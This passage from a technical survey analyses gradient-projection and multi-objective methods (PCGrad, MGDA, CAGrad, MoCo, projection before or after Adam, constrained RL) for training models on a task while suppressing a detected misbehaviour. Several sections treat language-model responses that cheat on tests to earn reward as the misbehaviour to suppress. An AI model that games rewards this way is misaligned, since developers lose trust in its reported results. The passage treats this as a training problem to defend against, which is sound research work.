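Yu and colleagues also give a version for non-convex losses. If the cosine never falls below some value α greater than −1, the bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α²). A worst cosine of −0.16 raises the bound by less than 3 percent, and a worst cosine of −0.99 multiplies it by about 50. For more than two tasks, the theorem also assumes that PCGrad's update stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum of the gradients. Yu and colleagues did not see stalling in their experiments, and they expect noise in sampled gradients to make exact opposition rare.

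Kurin and colleagues drop the convexity assumption and conclude that PCGrad with two tasks, like MGDA, can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall. They also measured the length of the summed gradient during their CelebA experiment without regularisation. Towards the end of training, it was longer under MGDA than under the plain sum, and MGDA's training loss was also higher. The effect was smaller under PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues see stopping early as part of the regularising effect described earlier. For a safety developer, it means that training ends at a trade-off between the task and safety objectives that the developer didn't choose.

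Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) address this problem in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* with a method called CAGrad. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and searches a ball of radius c‖g₀‖ around it for the update d that most helps the worst-served objective. The developer chooses c. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows it approaches MGDA. They prove that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss when c is below 1. When c is 1 or more, they guarantee only that its stopping points are Pareto stationary.

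The methods end in very different places in the worked example. For each row below, training starts from (0, 0) with −R and B as the two losses, and uses exact gradients and tiny steps.

| Method | End | R | B | R − B | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided projection | (−0.054, 0.327) | −2.33 | 0 | −2.33 | 2.05 |
| PCGrad | (−0.077, 0.325) | −2.38 | −0.02 | −2.36 | 2.08 |
| MGDA | (−0.106, 0.322) | −2.45 | −0.05 | −2.39 | 2.11 |
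| Plain sum, or CAGrad with c below 1 | (1, 0.5) | −0.625 | 1.125 | −1.75 | 1 |

Unlike one-sided projection, PCGrad and MGDA reduce misbehaviour, but they reach the Pareto front almost immediately and stop there. Both fall far short of the best value of R − B, which the plain sum optimises. Kurin and colleagues describe this gap.

CAGrad closes the gap by letting B rise from 0 to 1.125. Its guarantee is the strongest of the three for multi-task learning, where the average is the goal, but it does not protect any single objective. Liu and colleagues note that the method also works with other objectives in place of the average, so a developer could use R − λB. The developer would then have to choose λ, and many people use projection to avoid that choice.

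Liu and colleagues also tested how the starting point affects the result, using a two-parameter problem adapted from the PCGrad paper. Across five starting points, PCGrad and MGDA each reached different Pareto stationary points. In two of the five runs, ordinary gradient descent got stuck in a steep valley and never reached the Pareto front. On a small network that classified two overlaid images, PCGrad concentrated on one task and MGDA on the other.

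Quinton and Rey prove a stronger theorem for convex problems. Their method, UPGrad, projects each objective's gradient so that it conflicts with none of the others, then averages the results. With smooth convex losses and some further conditions, it converges to the Pareto front itself. For two objectives, PCGrad's update is twice UPGrad's, so the result also covers PCGrad with a suitable step size. It does not cover one-sided projection, because the proof requires every objective to keep a minimum weight in the update, and one-sided projection gives minus B a weight of zero whenever there is no conflict. That is why one-sided projection could stop at (0, 1) in the earlier convex example.

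### Several misbehaviours at once

A developer may want to suppress several misbehaviours, each with its own direction. Projecting against them one after another can fail, because removing the second component can restore some of the first. For example, suppose the task gradient is (1, 1) and the misbehaviour directions are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6). Removing the u₁ component leaves (0, 1), and then removing the u₂ component gives (0.48, 0.64), which has a u₁ component of 0.48.

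1. The gradient's inner product with u₁ is 1. Removing that component leaves (0, 1).
2. The inner product of (0, 1) with u₂ is 0.6. Removing that component leaves (0.48, 0.64).

The final update is perpendicular to u₂, but its inner product with u₁ is 0.48, so it raises the first misbehaviour again. Reversing the order doesn't help. The original gradient has a slightly negative inner product with u₂, so one-sided projection first leaves it unchanged, then removes its u₁ component. The result is (0, 1), which raises the second misbehaviour.

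The solution is to impose all the constraints together and take the update v closest to g_R that satisfies

g_Bᵢ · v ≤ 0  for every misbehaviour i

Here g_Bᵢ is the gradient of the ith misbehaviour score. In the example, the answer is v = 0 because the task gradient equals 2.33u₁ + 1.67u₂, so any step that increases reward must also increase at least one misbehaviour. Joint projection correctly stops here, while training continues under projecting in turn and one misbehaviour grows. In general, joint projection stops where g_R is zero or a weighted sum of the misbehaviour gradients with no negative weights. Each misbehaviour then has its own inherited exchange rate.

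Repeating the two removals would also work in this example, because each full round multiplies the remaining update by 0.64, shrinking it towards zero. Stopping after one round fails because the two directions are not perpendicular. Removing the whole subspace that contains them, as described in the first section, would also prevent any increase in either misbehaviour, but it would discard harmless progress. For example, a task gradient of (−1, −2) lowers both misbehaviours, and joint one-sided projection would leave it unchanged, but removing the subspace would reduce it to zero.

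Quinton and Rey trace the joint method to 2017 work on continual learning, which used it to stop a network forgetting earlier tasks. They show that the calculation needs only the inner products between gradients. With ten misbehaviours, the optimisation problem has about ten unknowns whatever the model's size, although the developer still has to compute the gradients.

PCGrad projects gradients in turn, so it has the same weakness with three or more objectives. Quinton and Rey give an example with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1), where every nonzero update harms at least one objective. PCGrad still produces one of four nonzero updates, depending on its random ordering, and their average is (0.6, 0).

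In their image-classification experiments, Quinton and Rey treated the loss on each training image as a separate objective, with 32 images in each batch. PCGrad's test accuracy was well below that of joint projection on five of the six datasets. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, PCGrad reached 49.1 percent and joint projection 69.3 percent. PCGrad did slightly better on the sixth dataset, CIFAR-10. A developer trying to prevent two or three misbehaviours has far fewer constraints, but joint projection takes so little compute at that scale that there is little reason to project against the constraints one at a time, as PCGrad does.

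### Projecting layer by layer

Developers often project each layer's gradient separately, because holding several complete gradients takes a lot of memory. One-sided projection keeps its basic guarantee when applied this way. The change in B is the sum of the changes due to each layer, so if no layer's update raises B, the full update cannot raise it either.

But projecting each layer separately prevents the layers from compensating for one another. Suppose a model has two layers of one weight each, with g_R = (2, 1) and g_B = (1, 1). Projecting the whole gradient gives (0.5, −0.5), which raises reward by 0.5 per unit of step size and leaves B unchanged. Reward rises because the change to the first layer adds two units of reward for each unit of misbehaviour it adds, while the change to the second removes only one unit of reward for each unit of misbehaviour it removes. Projecting each layer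 separately gives zero, because in each layer any change that raises reward also raises B.

Layerwise projection therefore has more stopping points. It stops when, in every layer, the task gradient is either zero or a positive multiple of the misbehaviour gradient. The multiple may differ between layers. Hoang and colleagues call the corresponding condition bucketwise Pareto stationarity, where a bucket is any fixed block of weights. Every Pareto stationary point satisfies it, but so do points like the one above, where changing several layers together would still help.

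Layerwise projection can also be more protective. If g_R = (2, −3) and g_B = (1, 1), the full gradients don't conflict, so ordinary one-sided projection leaves the update alone. Reward rises by 13 and B falls by 1. Projecting by layer removes the first component and keeps the second, so reward rises by only 9 but B falls by 3. Layerwise projection is a stricter constraint that gives at least as much protection at each step but reduces the reward gain.

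Hoang and colleagues prove that the bucketed version of MGDA converges to this wider set of stopping points. Dividing the model into buckets adds no new stopping points for CAGrad with c below 1, because the method still stops only where the gradient of the average loss is zero. Their analysis does not cover PCGrad.

The larger set of stopping points did no visible harm in their multilingual experiments. Averaged over all three methods and five ways of dividing the weights, bucketed training scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than whole-model training on a four-billion-parameter model. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the difference was at most 0.1 points in either direction, while the default bucket size cut peak memory from 85.9 to 61.3 gigabytes. Real layers have millions of weights, so each has far more room to adjust than the single weights in the example. Short fine-tuning runs may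 also end long before they reach a stopping point. The extra stopping points are more likely to matter in long reinforcement learning runs where a few layers account for most of the misbehaviour, which these experiments did not test.

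## Noisy gradients and adaptive optimizers

The stopping points in the previous section assume exact gradients and updates applied directly to the weights. In practice, a developer estimates g_R and g_B from a few hundred sampled responses, projects one estimate against the other, and usually passes the result to Adam, an optimizer that rescales the update for each weight separately. Estimation noise and Adam's rescaling can each let misbehaviour back in. Noise in the estimate of g_B is the harder problem, especially when the misbehaviour is rare. The rescaling usually does less damage, and a developer can correct for it by projecting after the optimizer instead of before.

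### Why the noise does not average out

A plain gradient step uses the estimated gradient directly, so errors from different batches cancel over many steps. Removing a fixed direction u from g_R preserves this cancellation because the result is linear in g_R. Most gradient surgery loses it because the weights are computed from the noisy gradients with a nonlinear rule, and the average output of such a rule generally differs from its output for the average gradients.

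Gradient noise can bias MGDA, which steps along the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients, even when the model has only one parameter. Suppose the true gradients of two losses are 0 and 1. The shortest average is 0, so training should stop. Now suppose noise turns the first gradient into 0.5 in half of the batches and −0.5 in the other half, while the second stays at 1. The shortest average is then 0.5 in the first half and 0 in the second, where the gradients can cancel. The average step is 0.25 instead of 0, so the model keeps moving.

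Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, identified this bias in the stochastic version of MGDA. An earlier convergence proof had dealt with it by making the batches larger and larger, which in reinforcement learning means sampling ever more responses per step. Their correction, called MoCo, works with a fixed batch size. It keeps a running estimate y of each objective's gradient and updates it at every step:

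y ← y − β(y − h)

Here h is the gradient from the latest batch and β is a small step size. MoCo uses these running estimates to update the weights gradually. The bias then shrinks towards zero during training, even when the losses are not convex.

The MoCo paper compared MoCo with stochastic MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad on a two-parameter problem with random noise added to the gradients. From some starting points, the other three methods all ended where both objectives could still have improved. MoCo reached the Pareto front from all five starting points, as MGDA did with exact gradients. Yu and colleagues had relied on noise to stop PCGrad from stalling where two gradients are exactly opposed, but noise can evidently also stop it from reaching the front.

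The correction made less difference on a realistic benchmark. On ten simulated robot tasks, PCGrad succeeded 72 percent of the time and MoCo 75 percent. Adding the correction to CAGrad raised its success rate from 83 to 86 percent. With only five runs per method and standard errors of two to five points, either gain could be due to chance.

### What it costs to avoid conflict

*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) examines why methods that avoid conflict often do no better than fixed weights. It studies three kinds of error. Optimisation error is how far the model is from Pareto stationarity on the training data. Generalisation error is the gap between that distance and the distance on new data. The third error is the distance between the average update and the exact MGDA direction, which helps every objective at once.

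MoDo has a setting γ that controls how fast the task weights respond to the gradients. At γ = 0 the weights are fixed, and at large γ the method behaves like MGDA. A larger γ keeps the update closer to the conflict-avoiding direction, but it increases the optimisation error and can make the result depend more on the particular training examples.

The table shows how fast the bound on total error (optimisation plus generalisation error) shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. The last column shows how much extra data is needed to halve the bound at each rate.

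| Losses | Must updates approach the conflict-avoiding direction? | Error bound | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | No | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Strongly convex | Yes | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Non-convex | No | n^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Non-convex | Yes | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times |

Fixed weights achieve the better rate in both settings, but they never approach the conflict-avoiding direction. This offers a theoretical explanation for the benchmark results in which a weighted sum matched gradient surgery. These rates are upper bounds, though, and real performance may be much better.

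Xiao, Ban and Ji (2023), in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning*, found a similar drawback when they counted the samples needed for optimisation alone. With their method, halving the permitted error takes about 4 times as many samples if the model only has to approach Pareto stationarity, and about 64 times as many if the update also has to stay equally close to the conflict-avoiding direction. With this added requirement, the figure is 256 times for MoDo and 1,024 for MoCo.

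None of these theorems covers one-sided projection, whose implicit penalty weight λ_t adjusts fully to every batch, as in MoDo when it updates its weights fastest. The generalisation results also assume a fixed training set, whereas reinforcement learning samples new responses at every step. The results still suggest that following a conflict-free direction closely requires much more data than training on a weighted sum.

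### A better rate from an AI-generated proof

*Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (Chen, July 2026) proves a much better bound for stochastic MGDA. Chen, who also led the trade-off paper, reports arriving at the proof by accident while preparing homework solutions for a graduate course. Chen gave ChatGPT 5.4 a precise statement of the problem and some supporting lemmas. The model produced the proof strategy, and Chen checked and reorganised the argument.

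The result applies when batch size grows in proportion to the step number. After T steps, the previous bound on the squared distance from Pareto stationarity shrank as T^(−1/4), while the new one shrinks as 1/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Because the batches grow, the total number of samples grows as T², so halving the bound now takes 4 times as many samples instead of 256 times as many.

The improvement comes from measuring the length of the MGDA update instead of its direction. A small error e in the gradients can change the direction by an amount proportional to √e, which is much larger than e, but it can change the length by at most e. Only the length is needed to tell whether the model is near a Pareto stationary point. Chen also applied the argument to versions of MoCo with constant batch sizes and obtained rates of T^(−1/2) and, with a more elaborate form of momentum, T^(−2/3).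 These match the known rates for single-objective training with the same kinds of momentum, which closed a gap between single-objective and multi-objective theory.

The theorem helps a safety developer less than its rates suggest. The proof works without comparing the noisy direction to the exact one, so it doesn't show that the noisy direction is accurate, and projection depends on that accuracy. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the final model, only about one picked at random from the training run.

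### Errors in the misbehaviour direction

Suppose the task gradient has a component of length 1 along the true misbehaviour direction u, and the developer's estimate û has cosine similarity c with u. Projection subtracts cû from this component, which reduces its length along u by c². At a cosine of 0.5, projection removes only a quarter of the component and also adds an error of length 0.43 perpendicular to u. Removing 90 percent of the component requires a cosine of 0.95.

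In a large model, the noise in a gradient estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient, so the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient falls to 0.5 when the noise is about 1.7 times as long as the true gradient. Noise that is tiny for each weight can easily add up to that length over billions of weights. The length of the noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses averaged, so raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 takes about 13 times as many responses.

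The loss can also be expressed as a penalty. The formula for λ_t divides by ‖g_B‖², and noise makes the estimated gradient longer than the true one. If the noise is 1.7 times as long as the true gradient, the estimate's squared length is four times too large, and the implicit penalty weight is on average a quarter of what it should be. A fixed penalty avoids this problem because λ stays at its chosen value and the noise in g_B enters the update linearly.

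These calculations assume that the errors in g_B are independent of the task gradient. That assumption fails if the developer estimates both from the same responses, because a response that cheats and earns full reward pushes both estimates the same way. MoDo and the method of Xiao and colleagues avoid this bias by computing inner products from two separate samples. But if different responses had perpendicular gradients, an estimate of g_B from one half of the batch would be perpendicular to every gradient in the other half. Safety projection would then remove nothing, and the update would still reinforce the cheats in the other half. Using the same responses exaggerates the conflict but also cancels the reinforcement that the batch would give its own cheats.

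### Noise in the conflict test

One-sided projection has a second source of bias, because it acts only when the estimated conflict is positive. Suppose the developer knows u exactly and the true conflict is zero, so no correction is needed. Let the estimate of g_R · u have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. In half of the batches it is positive, and projection removes it. In the other half it is negative, and projection leaves it alone. The average amount removed is

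E[max(0, X)] = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

where X is the estimated inner product. Without projection, the positive and negative errors would cancel. With it, only the negative ones remain, so the model moves against u by 0.4σ per unit of step size and misbehaviour falls.

Noise therefore turns one-sided projection into a mild penalty, and B drifts from its level at the start of training. The drift weakens as the true conflict grows, to about 0.08σ when the conflict equals σ and less than 0.01σ when it is twice that. Because σ depends on the number of responses in a batch, batch size becomes a safety setting, though few developers would choose it with this in mind. Cutting the batch to a quarter of its size doubles the drift at zero conflict.

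This bias is useful if the developer wants less misbehaviour and the direction is accurate. If the direction is mostly noise, the rule removes 0.4σ along an irrelevant direction at each step. This doesn't improve safety, although in a large model it probably does little harm to task performance.

### When misbehaviour is rare

A developer can estimate g_B only from responses that the detector flags. If misbehaviour occurs once in 1,000 responses, the probability that a batch of 512 contains none is 0.999⁵¹², or about 60 percent. In those batches the estimated g_B is zero, so projection removes nothing from the update. Another 31 percent of batches contain exactly one misbehaving response.

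The 60 percent figure somewhat overstates the danger, because a batch in which the model never cheats cannot reward cheating directly. Such a batch may still teach the model something that makes cheating more likely later, such as a habit of editing files near the tests. Projection is meant to remove these indirect effects too, but it cannot do so without examples of cheating.

A single cheating response gives a poor estimate of the gradient component that cheating responses share, because its gradient also reflects its topic and wording. Suppose the gradients of cheating responses all have equal length and any two have a cosine of 0.25. Each gradient then has a cosine of 0.5 with the average over many, so projecting out a single gradient removes a quarter of the shared component. Averaging ten examples raises the cosine to 0.88, and projection then removes 77 percent. If one response in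 1,000 is a cheat, collecting ten examples takes about 20 batches.

MoCo's running estimate could be one way to do this. With β = 0.1, it reduces noise about as much as averaging 19 batches would, and it gives the developer a direction to use in batches that contain no examples of the misbehaviour. But the older gradients come from a model that has since changed, so a smaller β reduces noise further but makes the direction more outdated. The developer could instead keep a store of prompts that tend to produce the misbehaviour and sample extra responses to them. This yields more examples from the current model, but those prompts may not resemble the cases where the misbehaviour appears naturally.

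### How Adam can restore what projection removed

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of the squared gradient (v). It changes the weight by roughly

η m / √v

so a weight with a history of large gradients gets a smaller multiplier. The multipliers differ between weights, and a vector that was perpendicular to the misbehaviour gradient may not be perpendicular after the rescaling.

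For example, let g_R be (2, 0) and g_B be (1, 1). Projection removes g_R's component along g_B and gives (1, −1), which leaves B unchanged. If the optimizer then multiplies the two coordinates by 1 and 0.1, the update becomes (1, −0.1). Its component along g_B is 0.9/√2, or about 0.64. Without projection, the component would be 1.41, so the optimizer has restored 45 percent of what projection removed.

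Projection subtracted g_B with a penalty weight of 1, but with this rescaling, holding B constant would have required a weight of 1.82. The error can also make misbehaviour fall, as it would with multipliers of 0.1 and 1, which give an update of (0.1, −1).

In a model with billions of weights, many such errors should cancel unless the multipliers are related to the misbehaviour direction. Three sets of measurements suggest that what remains is often small:

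| Setting | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving planners, one run | Share of an adapter layer's update inside the protected subspace | About 10% |
| Safety training of three language models | Share of the rescaled gradient inside the refusal subspace | 3.6 to 4.7% |
| Fine-tuning to remove a spurious correlation | Alignment of the final weight change with the blocked direction | 49 times lower on average than without projection |

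The first result comes from Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, who projected gradients before passing them to the optimizer so that a planner would not forget earlier driving scenarios. The second comes from Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. They wanted models to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they removed from those examples' gradients the directions associated with refusing harmful requests. Adam's rescaling put some of the removed component back, but the share in the refusal subspace was still 84 to 88 percent lower than without projection. They measured only the effect of this rescaling, not of momentum, and used no weight decay. The third comes from *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), which measured the accumulated change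 in the weights over the whole run.

A leak of only a few percent of the update may still be a sizeable fraction of the conflict. If g_R and g_B have a cosine of 0.05, only 5 percent of the plain gradient's length lies along the misbehaviour direction, so a 4 percent leak into that direction would restore most of the component there. The first two measurements cover whole subspaces, so the leak along any one direction within them is probably smaller.

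*Subspace Networks* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect leaks to fade. It proves that if the gradients of a weight matrix stay within a fixed subspace, Adam's updates become increasingly confined to that subspace as training continues. This result applies when the misbehaviour subspace is fixed, but not when the developer recomputes the direction at every step.

### Projecting after the optimizer

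The alternative is to let the optimizer work out its full update Δ first and then remove the harmful part:

Δ′ = Δ − (Δ · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B  if Δ · g_B > 0

In the example above, the optimizer leaves the raw gradient (2, 0) unchanged, and projection then gives (1, −1). Nothing rescales the update afterwards, so B stays constant to first order. Plain gradient descent multiplies every coordinate by the same step size, so projecting before or after scaling gives the same update.

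*UP-MOPD* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two orders directly. It trains one language model to imitate several specialised teacher models and uses projection to stop progress in one domain from harming another. One experiment combines medical and general abilities, and the other maths, code and instruction following. In the table, the first and last columns are averages over all the tests in each experiment.

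| Method | Medical and general, eight tests | Instruction following (one of the eight) | Maths, code and instructions, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 59.13 | 77.94 | 30.85 |
| Projection before the optimizer | 59.00 | 78.93 | 31.63 |
| Projection after the optimizer | 60.03 | 80.90 | 32.67 |

Projecting after the optimizer scored about one point higher on average than projecting before it in both experiments. In the medical experiment, projecting before the optimizer did no better on average than leaving the gradients alone. Projecting after the optimizer did worse in some individual comparisons, and a one-point difference could be partly due to chance, but the two experiments used different models and found similar gains.

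To see how often the order would matter, they also tested whether the raw gradient and the optimizer's update would each harm a domain in 1,391 steps of ordinary training. The results differed in about 10 percent of steps. In 8.3 percent, the gradient looked harmful but the update was safe, so a gradient test would have intervened unnecessarily. In 1.7 percent, or about 23 steps, the gradient looked safe but the update was harmful. Those 23 steps matter most to a developer who projects for safety, because a gradient test would have let them through.

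Projecting after the optimizer's step takes some extra engineering. Zhu and colleagues find the actual update by comparing high-precision copies of the weights from before and after the step. They then test the projected update again, because rounding can make it slightly harmful. These checks cover only the current batch, so they are subject to all the noise in g_B.

### Momentum and weight decay

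Momentum can reintroduce a removed direction if the developer recomputes that direction during training, but not if it stays fixed. With the usual setting, each new gradient makes up 10 percent of Adam's running average, and about 35 percent of the average comes from gradients at least ten steps old. If the developer always removes the same u, every gradient in the average is perpendicular to u, so the average is too. If the developer recomputes u, the older gradients are perpendicular to older directions, and their sum can point towards the current one. Momentum can then raise B even when the latest projected gradient would not.

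Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. AdamW, the common version of Adam that includes weight decay, applies it separately from the gradient, so projecting before the optimizer does not affect it. Whether decay raises or lowers misbehaviour depends on which weights are trained. If the developer trains only a small set of added weights that start at zero, decay pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, which may be safer. If they train the whole model, decay also shrinks the weights that earlier safety training shaped. Projecting after the optimizer covers both momentum and decay, since Δ includes them.

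*AdamO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from stored data, shows that one large gradient from an added constraint can suppress later learning. The gradient raises v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, and a larger v means smaller steps. Suppose a weight's task gradient is always 1 and a rare, heavily penalised misbehaviour produces a single gradient of 100. With Adam's usual settings, v rises from 1 to about 11, and later task steps shrink to 30 percent of their original size. A thousand steps later, they are still less than half their original size. An ordinary penalty on a rare misbehaviour can have this effect, while a correction applied after the optimizer does not enter v.

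### When Adam cancels a change of scale

Projection also shortens the gradient, but Adam tends to undo that because it divides by the typical size of recent gradients. Halving every gradient therefore leaves the updates almost unchanged. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) confirmed this in a small experiment with two tasks, each with its own Adam optimizer. Multiplying one loss by 10 and the other by 0.01 made no difference to training.

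In the earlier three-part example, rescaling the projected step to its original length sped up the unmeasured misbehaviour. Adam does roughly the same rescaling automatically when noise is low and the gradient is spread evenly over many weights. At a cosine of 0.16, however, projection shortens the gradient by only about 1 percent, so the effect matters only under strong conflict.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) faced a related problem in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their gradient routing method, GRAFT, multiplies the gradients from flagged responses by 0 for the added weights that the developer will keep and by 2 for the added weights that will be deleted. Adam would cancel the resulting change in each set's overall gradient scale, so they calculate its second-moment estimate, v, from the gradient with both multipliers set to 1, and its first-moment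 estimate, m, from the routed gradient.

A developer could do the same with projection by calculating Adam's m from the projected gradient and v from the original one. The update would then stay as short as projection made it, so the unmeasured component would not speed up. But Adam would still scale the updates to different weights by different amounts, so the developer would also need to project the final update to keep B from rising.

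## Projection against tuned penalties in reinforcement learning

Careful tests in supervised learning found little or no advantage for projection over a well-chosen weighted sum. Reinforcement learning could turn out differently because the model generates its own training data, so a method that learns a task sooner also starts collecting useful experience sooner, and a small early lead can grow. Most comparisons in reinforcement learning still follow the supervised pattern. Projection does best against a sum of badly scaled rewards, and its lead shrinks or disappears once researchers scale the rewards well. None of these comparisons tests one-sided safety projection against a penalty with a tuned weight.

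### Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, opening a door or pushing a block. Researchers train one policy on ten of the tasks or on all 50 and measure how often it succeeds. PCGrad at first seemed to have a large advantage in this kind of training. Yu and colleagues reported a gain of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning, and a later study also found that PCGrad outperformed the plain sum on Meta-World.

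Kurin and colleagues suspected that reward scale explained much of the gap. The plain sum had scored considerably lower in Yu's experiments than in the later study, and they attributed this to Yu's team not normalising the rewards. The later study normalised them with a moving average, but the results were sensitive to how fast the average moved, and two nearly identical experiences could enter the training data with very different rewards. Kurin and colleagues instead stored the raw rewards and divided them by their task's standard deviation each time they drew a training batch.

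They made two other changes, both standard in single-task reinforcement learning. They enlarged the replay buffer, the store of past experience that supplies the training batches, to four million steps, and they penalised large weights in the actor, the network that chooses the robot's actions. They also removed an inconsistency in the earlier code, which had used one exploration setting for all tasks with PCGrad but a separate setting for each task with the plain sum.

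With these changes, the plain sum matched PCGrad on ten tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and nine days with PCGrad, so a developer could try 14 settings of the plain sum in the time one PCGrad run takes.

Kurin and colleagues tuned the baseline, but not its task weights. They tried three buffer sizes and two strengths of the penalty on large network weights, and chose the better strength separately for each method, including PCGrad. They then reused the ten-task settings on 50 tasks. However, dividing each task's rewards by their standard deviation also weights the tasks, since a task whose rewards vary ten times as much gets a tenth of the weight. The result therefore supports the penalty view more directly than the name "plain sum" suggests. Kurin and colleagues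 speculate that PCGrad's slightly higher average on 50 tasks came from its random reweighting, which would even out differences in scale between the tasks.

### Thousands of simulated robots

Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, rebuilt Meta-World in a simulator that runs thousands of robots at once and added 20 parkour tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses obstacles. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, whereas the algorithm in Kurin's experiments reuses old experience. The choice between these two kinds of algorithm affected success more than the choice of multi-task method did.

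The table gives averages over ten runs. FAMO is a method that adjusts the task weights during training.

| Method | 50 arm tasks: success (%) | 95% interval | Hard parkour: share of course completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.3 | 60.9 to 65.4 | 54.5 |
| PCGrad | 59.7 | 55.5 to 64.1 | 56.0 |
| CAGrad | 67.7 | 64.8 to 70.5 | 55.9 |
| FAMO | 74.5 | 73.3 to 75.8 | 55.6 |

Joshi and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that resolving gradient conflict consistently improves performance. PCGrad averaged lower than the plain sum on the 50 arm tasks. On ten arm tasks, the interval for CAGrad (79.2 to 86.3 percent) was entirely below that for the plain sum (87.0 to 88.0 percent). PCGrad gained about 1.5 points on hard parkour and almost nothing on easy parkour.

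On 50 tasks, FAMO beat the equally weighted sum by 11 points and PCGrad by 15. It uses no projection and never computes a separate gradient for each task. Its update is a weighted sum whose weights change over time. These results suggest that the choice of weights mattered more than the removal of conflict.

PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The prediction serves as a baseline for judging whether an action went better than expected. Joshi and colleagues found conflicting gradients mainly in the critic and no similar conflict in the actor. When they dropped the critic and used the actual reward from each whole episode, as GRPO does, the plain sum's success rate on 50 tasks rose from 63.3 to 74.5 percent.

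PCGrad edits the gradients of both the policy and the critic, so part of any benefit it brings to robot training may come from the critic. A language model trained with GRPO has no critic, which makes the robot results a weaker guide to language models. Its reward and misbehaviour gradients can still conflict in the policy, but these experiments found little policy conflict for PCGrad to remove.

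Joshi and colleagues tuned PPO, including its network shape, but weighted every task equally in the sum. FAMO's result suggests that equal weights were far from the best choice for 50 tasks. Even so, PCGrad did not beat the equally weighted baseline on those tasks.

### Projecting the penalty to protect the task

A robot's reward usually combines task terms, such as running speed or distance from a goal, with regularisers, which penalise unwanted behaviour such as high motor torque or joints close to their limits. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) introduced GCR-PPO, which computes a separate gradient for each term. When a regulariser's gradient conflicts with a task gradient, GCR-PPO removes the conflicting part of the regulariser's gradient and leaves the task gradient unchanged. It uses PCGrad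 for conflicts between two task terms or two regularisers.

A safety projection does the opposite. In the two-parameter example from the first section, g_R is (3, 4) and g_B is (2, 0). Treating minus B as a regulariser under GCR-PPO's rule gives the update (1.72, 4.96), which raises reward by 25 per unit of step size, as much as the plain task gradient does, and misbehaviour by 3.44. The weighted sum in that example raised misbehaviour by 2, and one-sided projection did not raise it.

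Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO, which trains on the sum of all the terms, on 13 standard robot tasks. GCR-PPO earned more total reward on ten of them, with an average improvement of 4.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from two tasks. GCR-PPO earned 330 to PPO's 277 on a task with a simulated humanoid, and 33 to PPO's 23 on a task with a walking robot that also has to use its arms. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was about 0.6 percent. Gains tended to be larger on tasks where more pairs of terms conflicted.

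Harder tests added up to four objectives, such as stride length and energy use, to a humanoid running task, and up to six to a throwing task. GCR-PPO beat PPO in all 74 versions of the running task, by 80 percent on average. It did better in 73 of the 99 versions of the throwing task, where the average gain was only 2.6 percent.

Differences in tuning probably explain part of this pattern. According to Munn and colleagues, developers had already tuned the standard tasks and their rewards extensively for PPO, but not the added objectives. Munn and colleagues tuned an exploration setting for both methods on each standard task but did not search for better reward weights. The large gains on the running task therefore show that projection can help when nobody has balanced the weights in the summed reward, but a few trials with different weights might have helped as much.

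Part of GCR-PPO's improvement came from its critic, which predicts each reward term separately. Without any projection, this change improved performance on the standard tasks by 2.1 percent on average. PCGrad without priorities did about as well as GCR-PPO on those tasks, with a 4.8 percent improvement. But on the throwing task it scored 65 percent below ordinary PPO, so the priorities mattered when the objectives were hard to satisfy together.

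For safety, the study's main weakness is that it measures success by total reward, which can rise while one of the penalties gets worse. Munn and colleagues do not report the penalties separately. Because their rule protects the task from the penalties, a developer would want to know whether torque and joint strain increased.

### Methods that return to a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning, with its limit b on misbehaviour, offers a different baseline. Researchers in this field call the misbehaviour score the cost.

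The Lagrangian methods described in the first section are easy to add to an existing algorithm, but the multiplier λ takes time to adjust, so B can overshoot the limit or oscillate around it.

At every step, constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the nearby policy with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It bases both predictions on linear estimates of how R and B will change. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

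Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO) first takes a step that raises reward, then moves the policy to the closest point where the predicted cost meets the limit.

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) does not use a penalty weight λ. Before each update, it checks whether the cost is within its limit. If so, it takes a step to increase reward, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce the cost. Near the limit, it can alternate between the two, with each step partly undoing the last.

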